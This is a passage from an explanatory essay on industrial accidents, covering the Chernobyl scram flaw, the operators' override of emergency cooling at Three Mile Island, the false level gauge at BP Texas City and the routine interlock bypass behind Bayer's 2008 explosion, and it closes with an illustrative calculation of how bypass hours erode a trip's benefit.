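The distribution of power made matters worse. Xenon had collected in the middle of the core, and the chain reactions in the top and bottom halves were running almost independently, so the reactivity gained at the bottom could exceed the reactivity lost at the top. Nobody can reconstruct the exact distribution, but Chan and Dastur (1989) found in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000* that the scram added a similar amount of reactivity whatever the exact shape, so long as the power dipped in the middle.

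The commission reconstructed the next few seconds as follows. Power surged in the bottom two meters of the core. The fuel there broke up and touched the water, which flashed to steam, and several of the tubes burst. The pressure partly lifted the reactor's upper structure and jammed the rods about halfway down. With the tubes broken, water boiled off throughout the core, and the full steam effect followed.

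Not everyone accepts that the rods set off the surge. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* attributes the start of the accident mainly to a fall in pressure at the reactor inlet after the test began. That is hard to reconcile with the steady power while the turbine ran down. Dyatlov offered an explanation for the mismatch between the Abagyan group's models and the recorded alarms. He wrote that the instruments recorded only whole seconds, so the interval before the alarms could have been almost four seconds instead of three. This reduces the mismatch but does not prove that the rods alone were responsible.

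### The warning from Ignalina

Engineers had seen this effect more than two years earlier, in November and December 1983, when start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania showed that lowering the rods from the top could add reactivity. The commission writes that the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4 also revealed it in the same period.

On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that if an RBMK dropped to half power, for example because one turbine had stopped, xenon would reduce the margin, and a scram might then add reactivity. It expected a fuller analysis to find other dangerous situations. On 25 April 1986 Unit 4 was at half power with one turbine stopped.

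A second letter followed on 2 February 1984. The website Forgotten Chernobyl, which has a translation of a letter of that date, credits it to operators at Ignalina, while the IAEA report lists it under the institute that designed the reactor. According to the commission, the designers told every RBMK plant they intended to allow at most 150 of the 211 rods to be fully raised and to keep the others at least half a meter inside the core.

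The restriction was never added to the operating procedures. INSAG reported a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, and added that "apparently the matter was forgotten." The commission thought that a limit on fully raised rods might have prevented the accident, but it considered the designers' version too weak, because keeping 61 rods half a meter deep gives a margin of only 3 to 5, far below the 15 that the procedures already required.

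Changes to the equipment stalled as well. In 1977 the chief designer proposed that a scram also insert the reactor's short rods from below, which would have offset the added reactivity at the bottom. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, never received the change. Dyatlov says that a new rod design was ready in December 1984. The commission found no sign that the designers had calculated how bad the effect could become, which may explain why they did not treat it as urgent.

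### A missing trip

Better locks or stricter permissions could have kept the four protections that the crew bypassed or loosened working. But no trip enforced the limit on the reactivity margin, so locking every terminal in Unit 4 would not have stopped the operators from raising the same rods.

The operators could even have reached the same state without breaking a rule. In the commission's example, an RBMK is at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when a fault elsewhere in the plant makes the protection system cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts, where the procedures allowed the reactor to run indefinitely. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin to less than 15 rods. The procedures then required an immediate shutdown, which could have destroyed the reactor.

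A trip at 15 rods would probably have shut Unit 4 down at about 07:00 on 25 April, when a scram was weak but, by the later calculations, still reduced reactivity. It is less certain that the trip would have prevented the accident the following night. The margin fell from 24 rods at midnight to about 8 at 01:22, an average of one rod every five minutes, so a computer that took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it would have lagged two or three rods behind. The commission also suspected that a scram was already dangerous by about 00:30. As with the storage tank, the setpoint has to allow for the measurement delay and be reached while the protective action still works. Chernobyl therefore needed a limit higher than 15 rods and a faster instrument.

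An interlock that stopped operators from raising more rods once too many were out would have suited the problem better than a trip, because it would have kept the reactor away from the dangerous state without relying on the faulty scram.

### Instructions and the limits after 1986

The commission quoted a 1990 article by A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute, the body responsible for the reactor's scientific management. Kalugin wrote that years of running military reactors without accidents had led Soviet specialists to believe that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety, but that the accident had shown "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions". He argued that the reactor must shut down automatically when a quantity passes its limit, and that nobody should be able to switch that protection off deliberately. The commission agreed, but added that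 the RBMK's instructions had hardly been correct.

Legasov had conceded part of this in Vienna. He blamed the operators for ignoring the minimum number of rods, but also said the designers could easily have prevented the accident by technical means.

The instructions might have worked better if they had explained their reasons. The commission thought that operators who knew how a low margin affected the scram might have refused responsibility for preventing one. But an explanation would not have given them a quick way to read the margin, or a safe way to shut down once it had fallen too far.

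The Soviet authorities announced the main changes less than six weeks after the accident, before their delegation went to Vienna and blamed the staff. The table includes these changes and some later ones.

| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in steady running | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Margin that requires a shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Recalculation of the margin | Every 15 minutes | Every 5 minutes |
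| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 megawatts of heat |
| Highest position of the ordinary rods | Fully raised | 1.2 meters inside the core |
| Time to insert the rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds, with 24 extra rods that take under 2.5 seconds |

Some of these are still instructions, including the 700-megawatt limit. But engineers enforced the new highest position of the rods by moving the switch that stops a rod on its way up, so a stronger version of the restriction promised in 1984 became an interlock. The plants also added 80 or more fixed absorbers to each core, which reduced the steam effect from about 5β to about 1β, and later replaced the rods with ones that left no water beneath them.

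The 1986 plans included a device to scram the reactor automatically if the margin fell too low. In 1992 INSAG listed a numerical display of the margin in the control room among the completed measures, but it did not mention an automatic trip. Dyatlov criticized the higher margin, noting that the operator still had about 15 rods to work with, and called the large reserve an odd way of making a reactor safer. With the redesigned rods, however, a scram at a low margin no longer added power. The commission accepted that the margin now served to keep the power evenly distributed, as the operators had believed all along.

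## Overriding a working safety system at Three Mile Island

The scram worked at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, unlike at Chernobyl, where the scram itself was dangerous. On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 lost the water supply to its steam generators, and eight seconds later the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The emergency cooling also started automatically, about two minutes into the accident. About two and a half minutes later, an operator cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute (63 liters a second) to less than 100 because he thought the reactor had too much water, when it actually had too little. Within three hours, decay heat had severely damaged the core.

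The override at Three Mile Island was one of the main causes of the accident, whereas none of the bypasses at Chernobyl appears to have been a main cause. In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged the equipment good enough that, without human failures, the accident "would have been a minor incident."

### How the reactor lost its water

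Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor, which keeps the water in its core under enough pressure to stay liquid far above its usual boiling point. Pumps circulate this water in a closed circuit through the core and then steam generators, where it heats a separate supply called feedwater. The feedwater turns to steam, which drives the turbine and carries away the reactor's heat.

The pressure comes from the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the circuit by a pipe at its bottom. It holds water with steam above it. Heaters make more steam to raise the pressure, and a cold spray condenses steam to lower it. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. If that valve sticks open, operators can shut a block valve on the same line.

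At 04:00:36 the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed air that operated some of the valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. With no feedwater to remove heat, the water in the reactor circuit expanded, and its pressure rose about 100 pounds per square inch (psi) above the normal 2,155 psi (roughly 147 atmospheres).

| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
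|---|---|
| Within 8 seconds | The relief valve opens at 2,255 psi, as designed |
| 8 seconds | The reactor scrams |
| 13 seconds | The pressure is low enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 14 seconds | An operator sees that the emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block both of their lines |
| 1 min 45 s | The steam generators boil dry |
| 2 min | High-pressure injection starts automatically |
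| About 4½ min | An operator stops one injection pump and cuts the other to less than 100 gallons a minute |
| 5 to 5½ min | Water begins to boil throughout the reactor circuit |
| 8 min | An operator opens the emergency feedwater valves |
| 1 h 14 min | Operators stop two of the four pumps that circulate water through the core |
| 1 h 41 min | They stop the other two |
| 2 h 15 min | The water is below the top of the core |
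| 2 h 22 min | Operators close the block valve and end the leak |
| About 3 h 20 min | They restore high-pressure injection, for 18 minutes |

The blocked emergency feedwater lines are an example of a protective device left out of service. Staff had closed the two valves two days before the accident to test the pumps. Investigators could not establish whether nobody reopened them or somebody closed them again by mistake. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, but they confused the crew and contributed to the rise in the pressurizer's water level that misled them.

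### Why the gauge rose while the reactor emptied

Operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole circuit held. Normally, only the pressurizer contains steam and liquid fills the rest of the circuit, so a loss of water anywhere lowers the level in the pressurizer.

*Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications* (Anderson, 1986), a study for the US Department of Energy, reconstructs how this relationship broke down. According to the study, the level first rose from 5.7 to 6.5 meters as the water heated up and expanded, then fell to 4 meters after the scram as the water cooled and shrank. From about 54 seconds it climbed at some 1.5 meters a minute because the steam generators were drying out, the water was heating up again, and the operators had begun to pump in extra water through the ordinary supply.

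At about two minutes the pressure dropped to roughly 1,600 psi. The hottest water in the circuit, at the top of the reactor vessel, was about 318 °C and began to boil at that pressure. Steam takes up much more room than the water it came from, so the growing bubble pushed water out of the vessel and up into the pressurizer. Within six minutes the water level there had passed the top of the 10-meter gauge.

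The position of the leak made matters worse. Water was escaping through a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, and the flow toward the valve kept the tank full, whereas a broken pipe elsewhere in the circuit would have drained it. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, through the relief valve and a drain line that the operators had opened wider.

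After the accident, several investigators argued that the gauge must have been faulty, since a full pressurizer connected to a half-empty reactor seemed impossible. They suggested that hydrogen bubbles, boiling or a pressure shock had disturbed the water columns the gauge relied on, or that heat had damaged its electronics. Anderson rejected each explanation. The gauge had three independent transmitters, and the operators printed out all three readings twice. The readings agreed to within 22 centimeters at 43 minutes and 13 centimeters at 433 minutes. Anderson concluded that the gauge had been correct to within about 4 percent of its range. Experiments on a scale model of a reactor circuit showed a similar rise in level, as did a computer simulation of the first 100 minutes. Anderson could not explain a series of electrical faults in the pressurizer's heaters, which others had taken as evidence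 that the tank was empty. However, all except one of these faults occurred while the plant was pumping large amounts of water into the circuit.

The printout at 43 minutes could show whether a transmitter had failed, but not whether the pressurizer level still indicated how much water was in the reactor. Any indirect measure can stop tracking what it stands for, even when the reading is accurate. This includes the staff surveys that some AI developers use to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a stop.

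The nearly full pressurizer reassured the operators, but it stayed nearly full even after the core was partly dry. The pipe connecting it to the circuit dipped and rose again like the trap under a sink, and steam pushing up through the pipe kept the water from draining. Computer calculations indicated that the core would have stayed covered for up to an hour longer if the pressurizer had emptied into the circuit.

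Pressure was a much better guide. Adding water to a circuit full of liquid raises the pressure. Here the pressure kept falling while the injection pumps were adding 1,000 gallons a minute, and the temperature stopped changing, which together meant the circuit was leaking. After 30 minutes the pressure had settled at about 1,000 psi, less than half its normal value. The control panel showed both pressure and temperature but, as the President's Commission pointed out, did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived 45 minutes into the accident and later testified that he had never seen the water level so high while the pressure was low.

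### The lamp for the relief valve

The crew could have stopped the leak at any time by closing the block valve, but they believed the relief valve was already shut because a lamp on the panel had gone out. The lamp went out when the electric power that opened the valve went off. The President's Commission found that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The British HSE's guidance would have ruled out such a lamp.

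Other instruments correctly indicated that the valve was open. The pipe leading from it was hot, and one of the plant's emergency procedures stated that 200 °F (93 °C) in that pipe indicated an open relief valve. Another called for closing the block valve at 130 °F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled a reading of around 230 °F, and the recorded data reached 285 °F. He attributed the heat to the valve's brief opening at the start of the accident. He also knew that the pipe was normally close to 200 °F because either the relief valve or a neighboring one had been leaking slightly. Since the plant had already been running above the temperature at which its own procedure called for closing the block valve, a high reading no longer worked as a warning.

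The escaping water flowed into a tank, burst the tank's safety disc 15 minutes into the accident and ran onto the floor of the reactor building. A high-water alarm in the building's sump had sounded four minutes earlier. But more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

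It is still unclear who thought of closing the block valve. A representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had supplied the reactor, recalled asking about it in a conference call shortly after 06:00. Edward Frederick, the operator who had cut the injection, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and that the crew tried it because they could think of nothing else.

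### Training against a full pressurizer

If water fills the pressurizer completely, the circuit loses its cushion of steam. Small changes in the amount or temperature of the water can then cause large swings in pressure, which may damage the circuit. Operators called losing the steam cushion "going solid", and they were trained to prevent it. Frederick told the commission that the rapid rise in water level made him believe that the injection was "excessive" and that the system would soon be solid.

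The crew therefore cut the flow to protect the reactor. The Chernobyl crew blocked a trip to keep their reactor running, but the crew at Three Mile Island had no such motive, because their reactor had already shut down. They acted on the danger they knew about, unaware that they faced another, and drained still more water from the circuit to bring the level down.

The crew made a similar choice an hour later. Shortly after 05:00, the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared that the shaking would break the pumps or the pipes and, following their training, switched the pumps off. The pumps had been cooling the core by driving steam and water through it. After the last two stopped, the upper part of the core dried out and heated up until its metal cladding reacted with the steam.

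The equipment allowed the operators to cut the injection. The plant's emergency procedure for a loss of coolant required the operator to bypass the automatic safety signal, so taking manual control of the pumps was not in itself a violation. Anderson found that the crew overrode the signal several times during the accident. No instrument recorded how much water they let in, so later studies have had to estimate it.

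### Whether full injection would have saved the core

The President's Commission found that if the operators had not reduced the injection, the plant would have avoided core damage "in spite of a stuck-open PORV" (pilot-operated relief valve).

A rough calculation supports the finding. The circuit lost 32,000 gallons in 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute, and the injection pumps could supply about 1,000. The leak would have been faster if the pumps had kept the pressure up, but they could supply about three times the average loss. After the operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, the circuit lost water more than three times as fast as the pumps replaced it.

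The core was still in danger after the operators shut the valve at 06:22, because its top was already dry and they waited almost another hour to restore the injection. The investigators could not explain the delay. By 06:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water.

The commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. The building around the reactor held in most of the radioactivity, and the commission expected what escaped to cause, on average, 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. It estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, and more if it could not.

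### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same make of reactor. The reactor was at about 9 percent of full power when a false signal cut off feedwater to one of its steam generators. The pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. Because a relay was missing from its control circuit, the valve opened and closed nine times in quick succession. It stuck open the tenth time. High-pressure injection started after about three minutes. Steam formed in the circuit, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the crew stopped the injection.

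Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, has written that five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it. He worked out what was happening, and the crew found the open relief valve and shut the block valve about 21 minutes after the start. The low power and the short leak probably explain why the reactor was not damaged.

That December, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the event to the industry in *Current Events* (1977), a bulletin on recent operating experience, under the heading of valve malfunctions. The bulletin explains that steam forming in the circuit pushed water into the pressurizer, and says that this and the injection "restored" the level, as if a high level meant that the reactor had enough water. It does not mention that the operators had stopped the injection, so a reader at another plant would have learned to check a relay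 but not to leave the pumps running. It concludes that there had been no threat to public health and safety.

Several engineers saw the danger. On 1 November 1977 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox named Kelly wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse operator had stopped the injection without regard to the pressure, and proposed guidelines. According to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a colleague named Walters talked to the company's training department and replied nine days later that the operators had responded correctly given their training. Walters also assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

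About three months later, 13 months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company wrote a stronger memo. He warned that if the same event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its cover of water, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had also analyzed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC received his work. Neither organization passed any of these warnings to the plants. The President's Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems but never resolved them.

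One reason was that regulators and designers had concentrated on the largest accident they could imagine, the sudden break of a main cooling pipe. Equipment has to respond to such a break automatically because people would be too slow. A small leak develops slowly enough for operators to intervene, and the designers had assumed that intervention could only help. Roger Mattson, the NRC's director of systems safety, described this to the commission as a mindset in which the operator was "a force for good". Yet the Reactor Safety Study, a government assessment of 1974, had found that small leaks were much more likely than a large break and could have the same consequences. From the study's estimates and American reactors' combined operating time of more than 400 years, the commission concluded that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island by then.

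### Operator error or faithful training

Other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept this as a full explanation. It also cited the operators' poor training, confusing procedures that could be read as calling for what they did, the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents, and the design of the control room. Given these problems, it was convinced that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

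Derivan argues that the operators did what their instructors had taught them. Babcock & Wilcox taught them to control injection by the pressurizer level, which was right for a leak from the water-filled part of the circuit. Neither the company nor its competitor Westinghouse understood a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, so the training left it out. Derivan writes that an operator who let the injection fill the pressurizer would fail the company's certification exam. He counts about a dozen operators, at two plants, who cut back injection and were convinced that this was right.

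Individual carelessness does not explain why two separate crews cut the injection in response to the same readings. The Walters memo, as Derivan describes it, shows that the people responsible for training the operators shared their belief.

Derivan's account of the investigations is less convincing. He believes the President's Commission understood that Babcock & Wilcox had misjudged how its own reactor would behave, and left this out of its report to avoid influencing a lawsuit between the company and the plant's owner or raising doubts about other reactors. He offers no document to support this, and presents part of it as speculation. But the commission wrote that the lack of understanding behind the operators' actions "existed both within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and within the utility and its suppliers". Derivan also says the report lists operator error as a fundamental cause,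 although the commission said this explanation does not reach the fundamental causes. He has a personal interest in the verdict, since he supervised a crew that made the same mistake. He argues that he can be objective because his own event ended well.

Training also explains the crew's actions in the first few minutes better than their failure to find the leak over the next two hours. Derivan's crew had learned the same rules and still found the open valve in about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, the drain pipe was hot, there was water on the floor of the reactor building and the pressure was less than half of normal. The crew had not been trained to ignore these signs. They did face a harder situation than Derivan's crew, with far more decay heat and a flood of alarms. But the managers and engineers who joined them during the morning did not recognize the leak any sooner, so the failure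 went well beyond the four men on shift.

The owner could have replaced the operators if they had been careless, but a new crew with the same training would probably have cut the injection too. A lock on the pump controls would have saved this reactor, but operators sometimes have good reason to stop injection, so later rules specify when they may.

### A false level reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance and overfilled it with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through three relief valves into a disposal drum of an outdated design, with a stack open to the air. It shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded, probably when an idling diesel truck ignited it. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of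 which was 121 feet (37 meters) from the drum.

As at Three Mile Island, the operators trusted a level reading that seemed to show everything was in order, but here the gauge itself was wrong. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) compared its readings with the true levels, which it calculated afterward. The tower was 170 feet (52 meters) tall, and *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, in Oil & Gas Journal, gives its normal level as 6½ feet.

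| Time on 23 March | Reading on the gauge | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 feet (93%) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 8.4 feet (88%) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 8 feet (80%) | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 7.9 feet (78%) | 158 feet |

The sensor could measure only a five-foot band near the bottom of the tower, so it could not give a correct reading once the liquid rose above that band. The reading misled the operators because it stayed within the scale and slowly fell. The man at the control board told investigators that he thought the level was normal and expected it to drop as the tower heated up. He believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the sensor's range.

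According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operations staff reported before the restart that the sensor needed repair, but supervisors decided that the maintenance schedule left too little time. The glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for several years. After technicians had begun testing the alarms, a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up, then initialed the procedure as though they had finished.

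One of the tower's two high-level alarms never sounded. The other went off at 03:09, while the night shift was filling the tower, and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. Operators routinely filled the tower past that alarm during a start-up because a low level could stop the flow of liquid to the furnace that heated the tower, and a trip would then shut down the furnace and halt the start-up. That was the only trip they knew about, and the tower had none to prevent overfilling.

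As with the pressure at Three Mile Island, another reading conflicted with the reassuring one. The control system showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. The outlet valve was closed, so even the 4,100 was wrong. But on those figures the tower was gaining more than 600 barrels an hour while its level appeared to fall. The CSB found that the control board display did not make the imbalance clear enough to alert the operators.

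The CSB treated the operators' mistakes as immediate causes and looked for the underlying ones. It quoted the process safety expert Trevor Kletz, who compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity. BP had cut budgets and training staff, and the only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency. The operators were probably tired too. The 2007 report says they had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* says some people in key jobs had worked up to 39.

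At 12:42 the board operator, worried that nothing was leaving the tower, began to open the outlet valve. Liquid started to flow out at 12:59, and by 13:04 more was leaving than entering. But the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming liquid through a heat exchanger. The contents of the tower expanded, the level kept rising, and at 13:14 the tower overflowed.

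## Routine bypass in chemical plants

The crew at Three Mile Island cut back a safety system during an emergency they had misread. Some operators at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, routinely bypassed an interlock during startup, and for a long time nothing went wrong. On 28 August 2008 the vessel the interlock protected exploded and killed two workers.

The plant belonged to Bayer CropScience, Bayer's farm-chemicals business. The fullest account of the accident is the CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

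### The vessel and its interlocks

The unit made methomyl, an insecticide that Bayer sold and also used to make another insecticide, Larvin. Workers crystallized the methomyl out of a solvent and separated the crystals in centrifuges. Distillation then recovered most of the solvent and left a liquid containing up to about 22 percent methomyl. Before burning this liquid as boiler fuel, Bayer had to reduce the methomyl to about 0.5 percent. It did this by heating the liquid in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon (17,000-liter) pressure vessel, until the methomyl broke down.

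Methomyl can break down without any other chemical, releasing heat and gas, and it does so faster when it is hotter or more concentrated. In a vessel full of solvent at 135 °C, the incoming methomyl broke down almost as soon as it arrived, and the solvent diluted it and absorbed the heat. In a cool vessel, methomyl would build up, and once it began to break down, the heat released would make the rest break down faster. The treater's relief system could handle a concentration of about 1 percent, and the original designers had concluded that no relief system could save the vessel if the concentration exceeded the design limit.

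The operators therefore had to fill the treater to about 30 percent with clean solvent, circulate it, and heat it to 135 °C before letting in the waste liquid. Three interlocks held the feed valve shut until the temperature was high enough, the pressure was low enough and the solvent was circulating. Bypassing the temperature or pressure interlock required a password that the control-room operators were not supposed to have.

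### A heater five degrees short

The designers had first set the minimum temperature at 85 °C. In early runs, too little methomyl broke down at that temperature, so engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added a heater. More than one operator told the CSB that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. At that temperature, the interlock would keep the feed valve closed, so nobody could start the unit by following the written procedure.

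Some operators got around this by bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve by hand once the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the required temperature. The first methomyl to break down supplied the remaining heat. The CSB found that this breakdown did not release enough energy to cause an explosion. Each successful start-up gave the operators more reason to think the practice was harmless, which it was as long as the vessel was full of hot solvent.

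But the bypass removed the whole protection, not just the last five degrees of it, so the valve would open at 130 °C, at 60 °C or with the vessel empty. Bayer could have replaced the heater or, if its engineers had confirmed that starting at 125 °C was safe, lowered the setpoint to 125 °C. Lowering the setpoint would have been much safer than leaving it alone and letting people bypass it, because operators could have started the unit with the interlock still keeping methomyl out of a cold vessel.

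The CSB has given conflicting accounts of whether Bayer's managers knew that operators were bypassing the interlock. John Bresland, then its chairman, told a congressional committee in April 2009 that the practice was "longstanding and was known to Bayer managers and engineers", according to the CSB (2009). In its final report, the CSB wrote that management was so far removed from the process that it was unaware of the bypassing. But in a press release on that report, the CSB (2011) quoted its investigations manager, John Vorderbrueggen, as saying that operators had bypassed the interlock before "with managers' knowledge".

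The final report also contains evidence against its own statement. Supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that were a nuisance during start-up. Supervisors who did this must have known about the bypasses. Perhaps supervisors and some engineers knew and more senior managers did not. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer abolished the first-line supervisor in each unit and gave the work to self-directed teams, which left fewer people in a position to notice bypasses.

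Senior managers still had warnings. In 1993, when the French company Rhone-Poulenc owned the plant, an explosion in the same unit killed one worker. The investigators blamed a faulty flow indicator but also recommended revising the plant's rules on temporary bypasses, "such as during a unit startup". In 2005 a Bayer team reviewed the hazards of the process and observed that operators could make unauthorized changes in the control system, but it did not recommend restricting their access.

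The 2005 team also considered whether a runaway reaction could burst the treater, and concluded that the temperature interlock and the written procedure were enough protection. It covered 37 parts of the process in 12 days of six-hour meetings, or less than two hours for each. Nobody on the team seems to have known about the weak heater, although some unit operators attended the meetings for a few hours. Bayer therefore assessed the risk as if the interlock would be working, although some of its operators routinely bypassed it.

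### The restart

In the summer of 2008 Bayer shut the methomyl unit to replace the corroded treater and install a new computer control system. The staff restarted it before they finished testing the controls and instruments, working from an unapproved draft procedure. The operators knew the new system from the neighboring Larvin unit but had little training on it for methomyl. It displayed some quantities in unfamiliar units, so they attached conversion sheets to the desk. One operator told the CSB that "we were pretty much guessing" at the solvent settings.

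Management had not set a deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running down and demand for Larvin was high. The self-directed team decided when to start. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week, though the CSB could not determine whether fatigue had affected any particular decision.

The staff skipped a trial run in which they would have filled the treater with solvent alone and heated it, which would have exposed faulty equipment. When investigators asked who had decided to skip it, nobody could say. Upstream, a missing valve and a broken one had upset the solvent mixture, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. When the operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor had not made any methomyl. Laboratory samples showed as much as 4 percent methomyl in a liquid that should have contained 0.5 percent, but the staff did not review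 the results.

The dissolved methomyl also raised the liquid level in the centrifuges, and a high-level trip kept stopping them. The operators thought the trips were related to an electrical fault that was also stopping the centrifuges. They bypassed the trip and ran the centrifuges by hand, which removed a clue to the real problem. By then the liquid going to the treater contained as much as 40 percent methomyl, nearly twice the design figure.

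| Time on 28 August | Event |
|---|---|
| About 04:00 | An operator opens the feed valve by hand. The treater is cold and nearly empty, and the temperature and circulation interlocks are both in bypass |
| 06:00 | The night shift goes home without telling the day shift that the treater is filling, so nobody takes the morning sample |
| 18:14 | An operator starts the circulation pump, with the treater about 30 percent full and at 60 to 65 °C |
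| 18:38 | The temperature begins to climb |
| 22:21 | Circulation stops because of a programming error |
| 22:25 | The high-pressure alarm sounds. The control-room operator suspects a blocked vent and sends two colleagues to look |
| 22:33 | The treater bursts |

Someone had left the heater's steam valve closed, and the methomyl was heating itself. The control-room operator thought the heater was working because the temperature was rising much as it did in a normal start-up. The recorded data also falsely showed steam flowing to the heater. Blocked vents were a familiar problem on the old treater, but the new vent had not run long enough to clog. The CSB and Bayer both concluded that the cooling system could not have stopped the reaction even without the programming error.

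The relief system allowed for 280 pounds of methomyl, but the vessel held thousands. In April 2009 the CSB estimated the methomyl concentration at up to 20 percent (CSB, 2009), but it raised the estimate to at least 40 percent in its final report. The burst tore the 5,700-pound treater from its foundations and threw it into the production unit. One of the two men sent to check the vent died at the scene, and the other died in a burn center 41 days later. The fire burned for more than four hours, and the county's emergency director advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

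### The tank next door

A tank holding 13,700 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a raw material for methomyl, stood about 70 feet (21 meters) from the treater. MIC attacks the lungs and can kill at concentrations above about 21 parts per million. The treater flew away from the tank. Debris struck the steel-rope shield around the tank but did no damage, and when the tank's refrigeration lost power, an emergency generator took over.

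If the treater had flown the other way, it could have hit the tank's shield. The CSB calculated that a blow near the top of the shield might have pushed its frame into the tank's vent pipe and released MIC.

Nobody could be sure whether any MIC had escaped from broken pipes elsewhere in the unit. The unit's MIC monitor had malfunctioned in May, and its data recording had stopped two weeks before the explosion. The emergency staff assumed the monitor was working and took its silence to mean that there was no leak, or that the fire was consuming whatever leaked. The monitor had been left out of service, and it misled the staff just as the relief-valve lamp had misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

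Bayer then tried to keep documents about the accident from the public by claiming that they contained information sensitive to transport security. Its president later conceded to Congress that the company had partly wanted to prevent a public debate about MIC. In January 2011 Bayer announced that it would stop making and using MIC.

### Did the bypass cause the explosion?

In its 2011 press release, the CSB called the deliberate overriding of the interlock a principal cause. The final report's list of causes does not mention the interlock, but it does include feeding methomyl into a treater without first filling it with solvent and heating it, which the interlock was meant to prevent.

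If the temperature interlock had been active at 04:00, it would have kept the feed valve shut. The circulation interlock would have done the same, because the pump was off. The operators had bypassed the temperature interlock out of habit, while the programmers who installed the new control system had left the circulation interlock in bypass and nobody had noticed. With the steam valve closed, the solvent would have stayed far too cold for the temperature interlock to let the feed valve open, and the operators would have had to find out why. A feed of nearly twice the design strength might still have caused problems in a hot, properly filled treater, but the methomyl would have been breaking down as it arrived instead of collecting for 14 hours.

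Nobody had formally approved the workaround. The procedure forbade feeding a cold treater, and the CSB reported that Bayer had never put it through a management-of-change review. But supervisors had allowed the workaround in practice by leaving the system logged in under their passwords, which let anyone at the control desk defeat the interlock.

### What a hundred hours of bypass costs

The estimate for the storage tank assumed that danger was no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. If danger is more likely during a bypass, even a short one can remove most of a trip's benefit. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe Bayer or any other plant.

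A dangerous demand occurs when the process passes its limit and only the trip can stop it. A trip that fails on 0.5 percent of these demands misses one in 200, so it cuts the risk 200-fold. If operators bypass the trip for 100 of the 8,760 hours in a year, it misses every demand in those hours and 0.5 percent of the rest.

| | Share of demands that come during the bypass | Share of demands that get past | Cut in risk |
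|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 0 | 0.5% | 200-fold |
| 100 hours, demands spread evenly | 100 ÷ 8,760 = 1.14% | 1.14% + 0.5% × 98.86% = 1.64% | 61-fold |
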